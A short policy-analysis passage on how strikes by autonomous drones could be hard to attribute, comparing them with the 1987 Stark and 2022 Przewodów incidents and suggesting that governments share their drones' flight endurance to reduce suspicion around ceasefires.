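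Older weapons have caused more serious incidents, and in two of them a government with reason to be angry waited for an explanation and accepted it. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq called it a mistake, and the United States did not retaliate. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, but within a day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

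If a drone that chose its own target hits a foreign base, the reason may be harder to establish. There is no pilot to question and perhaps no video, and a government that meant to hit the base could blame the software. A flight log could help show what happened, but the explosion may destroy it. The foreign government would then have to judge the attacker's intentions by where it sent the drone and how long it let the drone search for a target.

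A strike just after a ceasefire begins would face the same suspicion, because an observer could not tell whether the drone had failed to receive the order or its commander had ignored it. Such cases are hard to identify, since the side that was hit would have a reason to call the strike a deliberate violation, and the side that launched it would have a reason to call it an accident. Governments could reduce the risk by telling each other in advance how long their last drones can stay in the air. This would reveal little, because both armies have captured enough of each other's drones to measure the batteries.
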